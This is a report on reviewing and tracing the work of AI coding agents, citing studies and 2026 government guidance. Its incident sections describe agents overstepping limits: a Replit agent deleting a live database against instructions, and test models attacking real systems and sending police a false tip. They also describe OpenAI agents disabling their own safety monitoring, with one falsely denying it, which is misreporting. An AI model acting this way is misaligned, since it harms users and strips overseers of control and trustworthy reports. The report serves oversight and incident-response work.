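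Few developers seem to work this way. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Only 21% of those asked about their reviewing habits reported doing related reviews together, and they did it to avoid switching between topics, not to judge the changes' combined effect. By contrast, 57% reported being more selective about which parts of a pull request they paid attention to.

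Grouping doesn't help when two developers give their agents separate tasks that conflict, or when the second half of a change arrives six months later under a new identifier. A very large group also brings back the original problem, since nobody can read a million-line port as a single change. For a task of that size, the reviewer can at best examine the plan, the irreversible steps and the tests.

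### AI reviewers in everyday use

Many companies now have AI systems comment on pull requests before human reviewers do, or instead of them. Field studies of how developers respond to these comments give very different figures, partly because they measure different things.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 GitHub projects up to September 2025. Only 31,073 of its 332,693 comments got a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. When CodeRabbit reported a fault in how the code worked, developers dismissed the comment as invalid 35.8% of the time, a category that includes false alarms and redundant or irrelevant suggestions. The rejection rate for all comments could be much lower, because developers may silently fix real faults and reply only to object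 to false ones.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, used a more generous measure, counting how often someone marked an AI reviewer's comment as resolved. Across 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects, the rate was 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so these rates overstate how often people followed the advice. However, developers had accepted 114 of the 470 unresolved comments with replies that the researchers read. They rejected 67 as incorrect, and in 112 cases explained that the code was that way on purpose. An AI reviewer often can't tell a deliberate choice from a mistake, which is also hard for an auditor when the reasons are missing.

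The evidence on leaving review to AI alone is weaker. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that had comments but no formal decision. Those with only AI reviewers were merged 45.2% of the time, and those with only human reviewers 68.4%. Poor AI comments may have contributed to the lower merge rate, but people may also not review a pull request because they never intended to merge it.

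Developers like AI review more than one might expect from these numbers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. Yet those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't, and if anything slightly more. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools slow people down. Among respondents, 54% found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

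### Why reviewers miss omissions

The login fault is an omission. The eight diffs lack the code that should end other logins, though none of their lines is wrong. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers notice such omissions. Their main set has 154 traces, each with the code and record of one attempt by GPT-5.4 to fix a real issue in an open-source Python project. Hidden tests from the projects showed that 101 of the attempts were defective. In 76 of these, the agent left out something the issue required. Nine broke something that had worked before, and the other 16 did not change the code.

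One issue was a request for Django, a framework for building websites, to reject certain values unless they were true or false. The agent added a check that the value was in the list `(True, False)`, along with a test. Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the code still accepted 1. A reviewer could easily miss this bug, because the diff contains the requested check and the reviewer has to think of the case it doesn't cover.

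Guo and colleagues had six models, mostly smaller or older than GPT-5.4, accept or reject each attempt or answer "uncertain". They measured three rates:

- **Catch** is the share of defective code that the reviewer rejects.
- **Over-rejection** is the share of acceptable code that it rejects.
- **Abstention** is the share of cases in which it answers "uncertain".

The catch rate is not very informative without the over-rejection rate, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The smallest model, Llama-3.1 8B, accepted all nine omissions in a preliminary set when it was given only the diff. The researchers then gave the models an organised but unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and possible gaps, and finally the results of the hidden tests. The table covers 122 traces that the researchers hadn't used to design the experiment. Where a model's size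 is known, it appears after the name in billions of parameters, which are the model's adjustable values.

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked summary | Over-rejection, unchecked summary | Catch, test results | Over-rejection, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
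| Qwen3 (235) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When given the unchecked summary, the models that caught more defects also rejected more good code, and larger models weren't consistently better. Llama-3.1 8B rejected a larger share of the good code than of the bad. When given test results, five of the six models caught more defects and rejected less good code. Guo and colleagues call a disputed point *groundable* if an independent check can settle it, and conclude that such checks matter more than the reviewer's size.

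The perfect scores need a caveat because the hidden tests also determined the right answers, so a reviewer only had to repeat the result it was given. Guo and colleagues largely acknowledge this by calling the condition an upper bound. Some models still made mistakes, which is perhaps more surprising than the perfect scores. The researchers recommend that software act directly on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

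A company reviewing new code has no hidden tests, so the researchers built a system that uses static analysis and tests written by another model, and sends unresolved cases to Llama-3.1 8B. On 121 traces, it caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable code. If 10% of a company's pull requests were defective, these rates would produce 76 correct rejections and 594 false ones for every 1,000 pull requests, and developers would soon ignore them. The most dependable signal was a generated test that failed on the new code, which was in fact defective 82% of the time. When a generated test passed, the code was acceptable only 30% of the time.

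This system would also have discarded the test needed to check the login replacement. It keeps a generated test only if the test fails on the old code, which makes sense when the task is to add something missing. But the old library ended other logins after a password change, so a test for that behavior would pass on the old code. To find lost behavior, a company needs tests that pass before the change and fail after it.

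### Does the session log help an AI reviewer?

A session log might help a reviewer see what is missing, since it contains the agent's assumptions. For the small models in Guo and colleagues' experiment, the complete record was no better than other evidence. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest benefit with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reviewed 339 programs written by coding agents. Of 882 known concerns, the model found 23.0% from the diff and repository alone, 25.9% with the full session log, and 30.4% when the log was organised into a map with links to the evidence.

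One of their examples shows how a log can help a reviewer. An agent gave cattrs, a Python library, a new way of converting data, and wrote that this would preserve developers' custom conversion rules. To test that claim, the reviewer registered a rule that always returned 999. When it ran the new code, it got 1, so the code was ignoring the rule. The agent's message only suggested where to look, and the reviewer had to run the program to establish the fault. In the login example, the sub-agent's remark that "the new library has no session table" could similarly have prompted a reviewer to check what the table had been for.

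Even the best result missed about 70% of the known concerns. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a third of the programs and, with the help of a correct solution, the list of concerns. If it tends to overlook a certain type of fault, that fault could be in the code but missing from both the review and the list.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer is most useful if it notices what the first one misses. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 30% of faults. The chance that both miss a given fault is

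P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 30% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults. If B misses 80% of the faults that A missed, both miss 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, so the second review adds little. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to an agent that writes code and a reviewer from the same model family. Without a separate specification, both work from the same code and probably share many assumptions. If the agent didn't consider old logins when it designed the tokens, the reviewer may not either.

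Research on general question-answering supports the concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are each accurate. A more accurate reviewer may therefore make mistakes more like those of the model that wrote the code. Models can also be worse at correcting their own errors than those of others. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models on average failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Reviewing the code in a new session, where it looks like someone else's, may partly avoid this problem.

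Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the two approaches on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than the original model. The study was small, had one author, and only a third of its material was code, but it gives some support for using a different, equally strong model for the second review.

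Evidence from running the program is the best answer to shared blind spots. If an old login still works after a password change, a test for this will fail even if the writer and reviewer both missed the problem. But a model that overlooked old logins when writing the code may also overlook them when writing tests. The evidence is most independent when the test comes from an earlier requirement, a customer complaint or a person who knows the system. Guo and colleagues used a separate test generator for the same reason.

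### Matching the pace of change to the capacity to check it

A company can also limit how many pull requests agents may open. In the queue model, this keeps arrivals below the review rate, so agents wait and reviewers don't have to rush. Adams and colleagues describe daily caps at Meta ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes for each set of instructions. The higher cap protects the systems that merge code more than it protects human reviewers, because one person reviewing 2,000 changes in eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each.

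Another option is to limit the size of pull requests. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of developers found a pull request too large at least half the time, but only 18% had used or seen a rule that blocks large ones. Smaller pull requests are easier to read and undo. However, the login replacement already consisted of eight small ones, and an agent can satisfy any size limit by splitting its work further. A size limit therefore works best with review by task, so that splitting the work doesn't lower its risk score.

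Staged release limits the harm from whatever review misses. The company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for problems and then expands in steps. The first stage has to last long enough for the fault to occur. Suppose that on an average day 50 customers change their password and then carry on using an old login on another device. With 1% of customers on the new version, the fault would occur about 0.5 times a day. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one in *t* days is

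1 − e^(−0.5*t*)

This chance is 39% after one day and 97% after a week, so a one-day trial would probably miss the fault. Even after a week, the company would notice only if it was counting requests from logins older than the latest password change. Meta also releases changes in stages and watches logs for trouble, but such monitoring finds only problems that somebody decided to measure.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, depends on the order of the changes. Until pull request 6, the account service still writes to the session table, so the company could restore the old website, staff tool and change-password page, and a password change would end other logins again. Pull request 6 removes the table, so after that the old website would look for logins that no longer exist. The company would do better to release pull requests 1 to 5, wait several weeks, and only then delete the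 table, the tests and the old library. Keeping an unused table for a month takes almost no resources, but a job the agent finished in an afternoon stays open until the company has had time to see whether it worked.

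## Tracing incidents back to an agent's actions

Some faults get past review and staged release, and then a customer or an outsider notices the damage. An investigator has to identify the action that did the damage, find its cause, and decide who is responsible. Each step needs different evidence, as the login example shows.

| Finding | In the login example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
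| Action | Pull requests 3 and 5 let old logins survive a password change | Version history and deployment records |
| Cause | The agent chose tokens, and no test or reviewer covered the combined effect | Session log, tests and review records |
| Responsibility | The developer, the reviewers, their managers or the agent's vendor | Company rules, contracts and the law |

In the incidents that companies and journalists have made public, investigators usually established the action. The cause and the responsibility were more often disputed.

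### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin was working with the agent daily and discovered the loss himself. His main record was the conversation, and he posted screenshots of it. When he asked what had happened, the agent admitted deleting the data and wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked.

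Nobody seriously disputed that the agent deleted the data. The evidence for why it did so is much weaker, because the agent said it had "panicked" only afterwards, in reply to a question. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application could no longer reach its users' data. This separation protects the data regardless of why an agent runs the command.

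### Amazon's outages and its approval rules

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption the previous December. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. The newspaper's sources inside Amazon said engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

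Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It later introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

These accounts can be reconciled, because the sources described the action and Amazon described the permission that made it possible. It is still unclear whether an engineer with the same permission would have deleted the environment. The session log could show what the agent had read and whether it considered a smaller repair, but the public has only the two accounts.

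In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon meeting about a series of outages, including one of nearly six hours on its shopping site. A briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors, and the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

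If that is right, the version history would look as if people had written every change. An investigator would need the wiki page as it was that day and the engineer's conversation with the tool. A rule about AI-assisted changes has a similar weakness, because it applies only to changes that somebody has identified as such. It also gives senior engineers more to review.

### Anthropic's search for tests that reached real systems

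Some incidents are harder to notice than deleted data or broken websites. Anthropic had to search its records to learn that its models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 records before its first disclosure, on 30 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the wider search that followed.

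The search found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

A search of this size needs software that makes very few mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, it would produce 48,100 false alarms:

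481,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 48,100

At five minutes each, checking them would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work, to find four incidents.

The software a company uses to find incidents also misses some. The company can estimate how many by adding invented incidents to the records and counting how many the software finds. If it finds 40 of 50 invented incidents and four real ones, the estimate is that about five real incidents happened (4 ÷ 0.8). The estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to recognise than invented ones.

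The transcripts showed what the models did, but explanations of why they did it differed. The Next Web emphasizes the misconfiguration and argues that the models simply believed the information in their environment. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. The mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain its behavior, and Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. It found no attempt to hide evidence and published a transcript so that others could check the analysis.

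Editing the transcript is a version of the test suggested earlier for the login agent, in which a company reruns the agent with and without a suspected cause. Anthropic could run this test because it still had both the transcript and the model.

Determining who was responsible involves records other than session logs. Axios reports that the internet connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Evidence of that misunderstanding would be in emails, contracts and setup documents. Even a complete session log would contain only its consequences.

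### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic published another review of past records, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. One case in it was a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a form for witnesses.

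According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The tip claimed that someone "matching the description" had been seen, although the website gave no description of the killer.

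The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The department had the message but no reason to connect it with an AI test, and Anthropic had a transcript that nobody had examined. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, and that the police called the delay in detection and reporting unacceptable. The incident was disclosed publicly 83 days after the tip. If Anthropic had kept the transcript for only 30 days, Claude Code's default for files on a developer's machine, it would have been deleted by 17 August.

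The review also found models exploiting flaws in outside servers and working around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

Searches can miss incidents they weren't designed to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitors that searched transcripts of recent tests for models escaping a sandbox (the isolated test environment) or using mistakes in its setup. They found that models had used several such mistakes, without harming outside systems. Those search criteria would not have covered the police tip, because the model was supposed to be on the open web. Anthropic has also added a classifier that works while the model is running. If it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts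 a person. For behavior the classifier recognises, this could cut the delay in detection from months to seconds.

### OpenAI's agents and their monitoring

An agent's actions can also affect the records themselves. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that on 20 October OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

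OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but said it had no satisfying explanation. What the agents did is therefore much better established than why they did it. For an investigator, the denial matters more than whether the agent meant to deceive. An agent's answer about its own monitoring is weak evidence unless a record outside the agent's control supports it.

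Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that existing incident response frameworks don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe.

### Why public incidents are a selected sample

These cases don't show how often agents cause harm or which kinds of harm are most common. They became public because a user posted screenshots, employees talked to a newspaper, or a company searched its records and published the results. Companies that don't search their records have no such results to publish. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the AI companies' own researchers consider it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes occurred over the summer. This figure is a guess, but it is far higher than the number of published cases.

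Recorded detection delays are also biased toward short delays, because a delay is known only once somebody detects the incident. Suppose agents introduce 100 faults on the same day. People notice 20 within a week and another 30 over the next six months, but never notice the other 50. In a survey after one week, every known fault would have taken a week or less to discover. A survey after six months would still leave out the 50 faults that nobody noticed.

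The sample is also skewed toward faults with one obvious action, such as a deleted database, an uploaded package or a submitted form. None of the published cases closely resembles the login replacement, where two ordinary edits each removed the same protection. Faults of that kind may be rare, or companies may record them as ordinary bugs without investigating the agent's role. Success in tracing the published incidents is therefore poor evidence that investigators could trace a system-wide change.

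### The ten practices for AI agent incidents

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and handling such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although it may also apply to those that use them. NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document lists ten practices in five stages:

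| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on what agents can do |
| | 2. Get staff and procedures ready for an incident |
| Detect | 3. Watch for behavior nobody expected |
| | 4. Check that the monitors work, and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence |
| | 6. Limit the damage and stop the agent's unwanted actions |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve containment before restarting agents |
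| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected |
| | 9. Tell the government |
| | 10. Publish information about the incident |

Several of the recommended controls would also make tracing easier. The agencies advise organisations to limit agents to a list of approved network addresses and to send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. In the cybersecurity tests, a gateway would have kept a separate record of contact with outside systems, and an approved list would probably have blocked that contact. Single-use infrastructure, which the organisation discards after one task, keeps traces of different runs separate, but investigators need the organisation to copy the logs before discarding it.

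The agencies also recommend channels for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel helps a company whose website an agent has attacked, if the company can tell whose agent it was. It wouldn't have helped the Philadelphia police, who had no way to know that the tip came from a test.

Johnson notes that the guidance cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their tests, because there is too much data for people to examine. Validating the monitors is therefore especially important, and one way to do it is to plant invented incidents.

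### What counts as a control incident

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, and the policies may be explicit or implicit. An uninstructed action is one that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

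The deletion at Replit fits the definition of a control incident well, because Lemkin had explicitly prohibited further changes. The false police tip fits only if there was an implicit policy against deceiving strangers, which seems a reasonable assumption. Prompt injection generally doesn't count, because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. If a sentence in the new library's documentation made the login agent leak tokens, the company would have a cybersecurity incident, but the agent's following that sentence wouldn't make it a control incident.

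The login fault probably doesn't qualify either, because the agent replaced the library as instructed and didn't evade review or any limit on its task. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent, which would include the fault. The NSA also encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. The classification shouldn't matter much to the company in the example, which has a security incident to investigate either way because an intruder had access to a customer's account.

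### Evidence in the login example

Suppose the customer complains on 20 June, 39 days after the sub-agent's run. Under the practice for handling evidence, the company should collect and keep its records before trying to explain the fault, starting with those that will disappear soonest.

| Evidence | State on 20 June | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Website request logs | Available, but the oldest entries may soon disappear | Find logins that outlived a password change |
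| Transcript on Maria's machine | Probably deleted around 11 June | Show the complete run |
| Transcript at the model provider | Available only if the company's plan covers it | Show the instruction, messages and tool calls |
| The library's guide as the agent read it | Available only if the log saved a copy | Test the agent's stated reason |
| Commits, reviews and deployment records | Available | Find when the fault reached users |

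The company should first suspend automatic deletion, copy what is left and save a hash of each copy on a separate system. If an agent helps with the investigation, it should be able to read the copies but not change the originals.

The company can also use the request logs to find out who else was affected. For every password change since the fault reached users, it looks for later requests with a token issued before the change. Suppose old tokens remained in use after 300 of 6,000 password changes. In 280 of these cases, the requests came from a device already used with the account, and in 20 they came from an unfamiliar one. Investigators would contact those 20 customers first, but they couldn't dismiss the other 280, because an intruder may have been using one of the familiar devices for months.

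To stop the immediate harm, the company can replace the key that signs the tokens, which invalidates every existing token and forces all customers to log in again. It should first save a record of recent token use, since investigators will no longer be able to watch the intruder afterward. The new key is a temporary remedy, because password changes will still leave old tokens valid until the company repairs the code.

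### Recovery and the return of the agent

Before the login agent resumes work, the company has to verify that both the repair and the limits on the agent are effective. It can start with the missing two-device test of a password change. Running it on three versions of the whole system gives more information than running it only on the repaired one:

| Version | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Before the login replacement | Pass |
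| After the eight pull requests | Fail |
| After the repair | Pass |

A test that passes on the old version and fails on the replacement confirms that the replacement introduced the fault, and a pass on the repaired version shows that the repair works in this case. The old version should run in a separate test environment with its own session table, because pull request 6 deleted the live table.

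The company could then give the agent the original instruction 20 times in the test environment. If 12 runs reproduce the fault and the new test blocks all 12, the agent still makes the mistake, but the test catches it. If the test misses two, the agent shouldn't return to login code yet. The company can do this without knowing why the agent chose tokens, which is useful if the transcript is gone.

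Restarting the agent is also a management decision. Johnson reports that the guidance asks executives to be personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, after hearing about the risks. For a single login agent, the owner of login behavior could probably decide after reviewing the test results and what evidence is missing.

### Who is responsible

In the login example, investigators can establish from the records that Maria gave a one-line instruction, that eight approvals followed, and that nobody owned login behavior across the three repositories. They can't determine from the records how much each of these facts should count in assigning responsibility. The vendor might share responsibility if it had promised safeguards that didn't work, but investigators would need the contract to judge that.

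Blaming the agent also doesn't settle who is responsible, because an agent can't compensate the customer or change the company's procedures. Replit's chief executive accepted that the company's product should have prevented the deletion, while Amazon attributed its December outage to user error. Both companies then changed the access arrangements that had allowed the damage.

General rules for tracing incidents back to an agent's actions are unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists both evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. Before those rules are finished, a company can name a person responsible for the combined result of each agent task.

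## What government security guidance asks for

In 2026, cyber security agencies in several countries published advice on AI agents, much of it about records, approvals and naming who is responsible. A company that followed this advice would have better evidence about the login replacement. But the rule most likely to have prevented the fault is older and covers what software should do when a password changes.

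### The joint Five Eyes guidance

The broadest text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries. It covers all kinds of agents and is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate them. A law firm's note, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), dates the guidance to 1 May 2026.

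The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability. Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an agent's action. An agent may start sub-agents that its operators can't see, or use tools that work outside the area the operators monitor. The same prompt can also lead to different actions on different runs. In one hypothetical scenario, several agents plan, look up and carry out a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent made one limited decision and the logs are fragmented, so investigators can't tell which decision or design choice caused the error. The login replacement has much the same structure.

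The agencies' main remedy is comprehensive logging by default. They want one audit log for all exchanges between agents, with the results of tool calls in a form people can read. In the login example, such a log would put the website sub-agent's message that "the new library has no session table" beside the records of the work on the account service, which still had the table.

The guidance also says that agents should run in isolated environments without write access to the logs, and that the system should hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it. Another scenario illustrates the risk of letting agents delete logs. Someone outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has broad permissions, so it does both.

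Many coding agents don't meet this recommendation as installed. For example, an agent with the developer's permissions could usually edit or delete Claude Code's local transcript. To comply, a company would have to send each event to a server that the agent has no credentials for.

The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs and flag differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did. These checks could expose a false denial like the one OpenAI disclosed in October, or a report that all tests passed when the log contains no test run. The monitors need separate sources, because two monitors that read the same transcript will both miss an entry deleted from it.

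Finally, the agencies want operators, and never the agent itself, to decide which actions need human approval. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes. How much work this creates depends on where the company draws the line. Suppose its agents make 20,000 tool calls a day and each approval takes two minutes:

| Share of calls that need approval | Approvals a day | Time a day |
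|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | More than 13 hours |
| 0.2% | 40 | 80 minutes |

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which co-wrote the guidance, that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. At 400 approvals a day, the approval step would have the same problem. The agencies list deleting critical records among the actions that need a person's approval. That rule would have added little in the login replacement, where a person had already approved pull request 6 because the session table no longer looked critical.

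### Australia's controls for software development

The Australian directorate also publishes the Information Security Manual, a large set of numbered security controls. One chapter, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), applies to code written with or by AI, and its September edition states that references to software developers cover both humans and AI. An agent's work therefore has to meet the same controls as Maria's. These are the ones that matter most for tracing:

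| Control | What the organisation should do | In the login example |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-2025 | Use an issue tracker to link each development task to the request, decision, bug or security issue behind it | Link all eight pull requests to "replace the login library" |
| ISM-2023, ISM-2024 | Maintain one authoritative source for software, and use it for all development | Keep the agent's work in the three repositories, with a log of who changed what |
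| ISM-2034 | Document security design decisions, and review them throughout development | Record the move from the session table to tokens |
| ISM-2060, ISM-2061 | Review code for secure design and programming, and hold peer reviews of critical and security-related components | Review the login code in all three repositories |
| ISM-2056 | Produce a build provenance and give it to the software's users | Show how each release was built |
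| ISM-2155 | Use reproducible builds | Let others confirm that a release came from the stated source code |
| ISM-2159 | Log agents' tool calls, external requests and outputs centrally, in enough detail for an investigation | Keep the events of run 4417 |

The directorate explains that under ISM-2025, developers should be able to trace every change, including updates and bug fixes, back to a documented request or decision. The invented company lacked this link. The control doesn't require a link from a change to its effects, and an issue titled "replace the login library" wouldn't mention tokens.

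Following ISM-2034 comes closest to recording why the design changed, but only if somebody notices that the agent has made a security decision, and nobody did in the example. A company could instruct its agents to write a short decision record whenever they change how the software checks a user's identity, and require a person to approve the record before the agent opens any pull requests. The agent's stated reason might still be wrong, but a person would at least have to approve the move to tokens as one decision.

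Applying controls meant for people to AI also has some odd results. The guidelines don't define a "peer", so a company could argue that a second agent's review of the login agent's code counts as peer review. That argument fits poorly with the directorate's advice on testing, which is that AI models should supplement traditional security testing and skilled people should validate the models' findings. Another control, ISM-2038, calls for a register of developers' security knowledge and skills. Maria's entry might list a course she has completed. The company could enter test results for an agent, but these could be out of date as soon as the model or harness is updated.

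The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) lists several new controls for agents. Each agent should have a unique identity, separate from those of staff and other agents (ISM-2133). A register should record each agent's owner, purpose, accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and access to data (ISM-2134 and ISM-2135). An agent's tools should be limited to what both the user's permissions and the agent's task allow (ISM-2157), as Thakker also recommends. Short-lived credentials are preferable to permanent ones (ISM-2141), and a human should approve sensitive or high-impact actions before the agent takes them (ISM-2113).

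The list of fields for the register doesn't include the model or the harness, which is surprising given how much attention the directorate has paid to harnesses. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* dates the directorate's update on them to 13 July. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces separate guidance on how they influence security, governance and operational risk. If a harness update silently broke logging for two weeks, two extra columns for the model and harness, with version numbers and dates, would be enough to show which agents had used it.

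Three of the manual's controls concern the login fault. Under ISM-2049, software should make affected users log in again when their credentials change. Under ISM-2066, the server should manage web sessions centrally, which the website stopped doing with pull request 3. Both controls date from June 2025, almost a year before the agent's run. Under ISM-2148, new in September 2026, organisations should revoke active sessions and tokens after a password reset. Before the agent started, the company needed a written requirement that a password change must end other logins. ISM-2049 is that requirement, and a test based on it would have failed whichever of pull requests 3 and 5 reached customers first, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

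### Canadian and British advice

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (26 October 2026) is specifically about AI-written software. It addresses anyone in an organisation who uses or oversees vibe coding, in which a person describes the software in plain language and an AI tool generates the code. The person remains responsible for directing the work and validating the result. The centre lists code provenance among the security risks and wants organisations to increase review, testing and approval as the risk of the code rises. Its low-risk example is a prototype without sensitive data. Its high-risk example is an authentication tool that handles secrets or personal information, a description that fits the account service well.

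The centre also warns about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and advises people to ask neutral questions. If Maria asks, "This still logs everyone out after a password change, right?", she encourages the agent to say yes. If she asks what happens to a login on another device, the agent has to work out an answer. An auditor who reads in a session log that the agent confirmed Maria's assumption can tell that she asked, but not whether anyone checked.

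The NCSC first offered suggestions on vibe coding in March 2026, in a blog post by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists them, including AI review of all code, even human-written code, and proof of where a model came from, so that users can be confident it won't put back doors in their software. Knowing a model's provenance wouldn't help anyone trace a particular line of code. Chismon also recommends deterministic guardrails, which are fixed rules that limit what code can do, even if an attacker has compromised it. A rule that stopped the website from contacting unknown servers would have blocked the token theft in the prompt injection example, whatever the agent had written.

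The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* quotes the agency's admission in the post that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce" to make such software safer.

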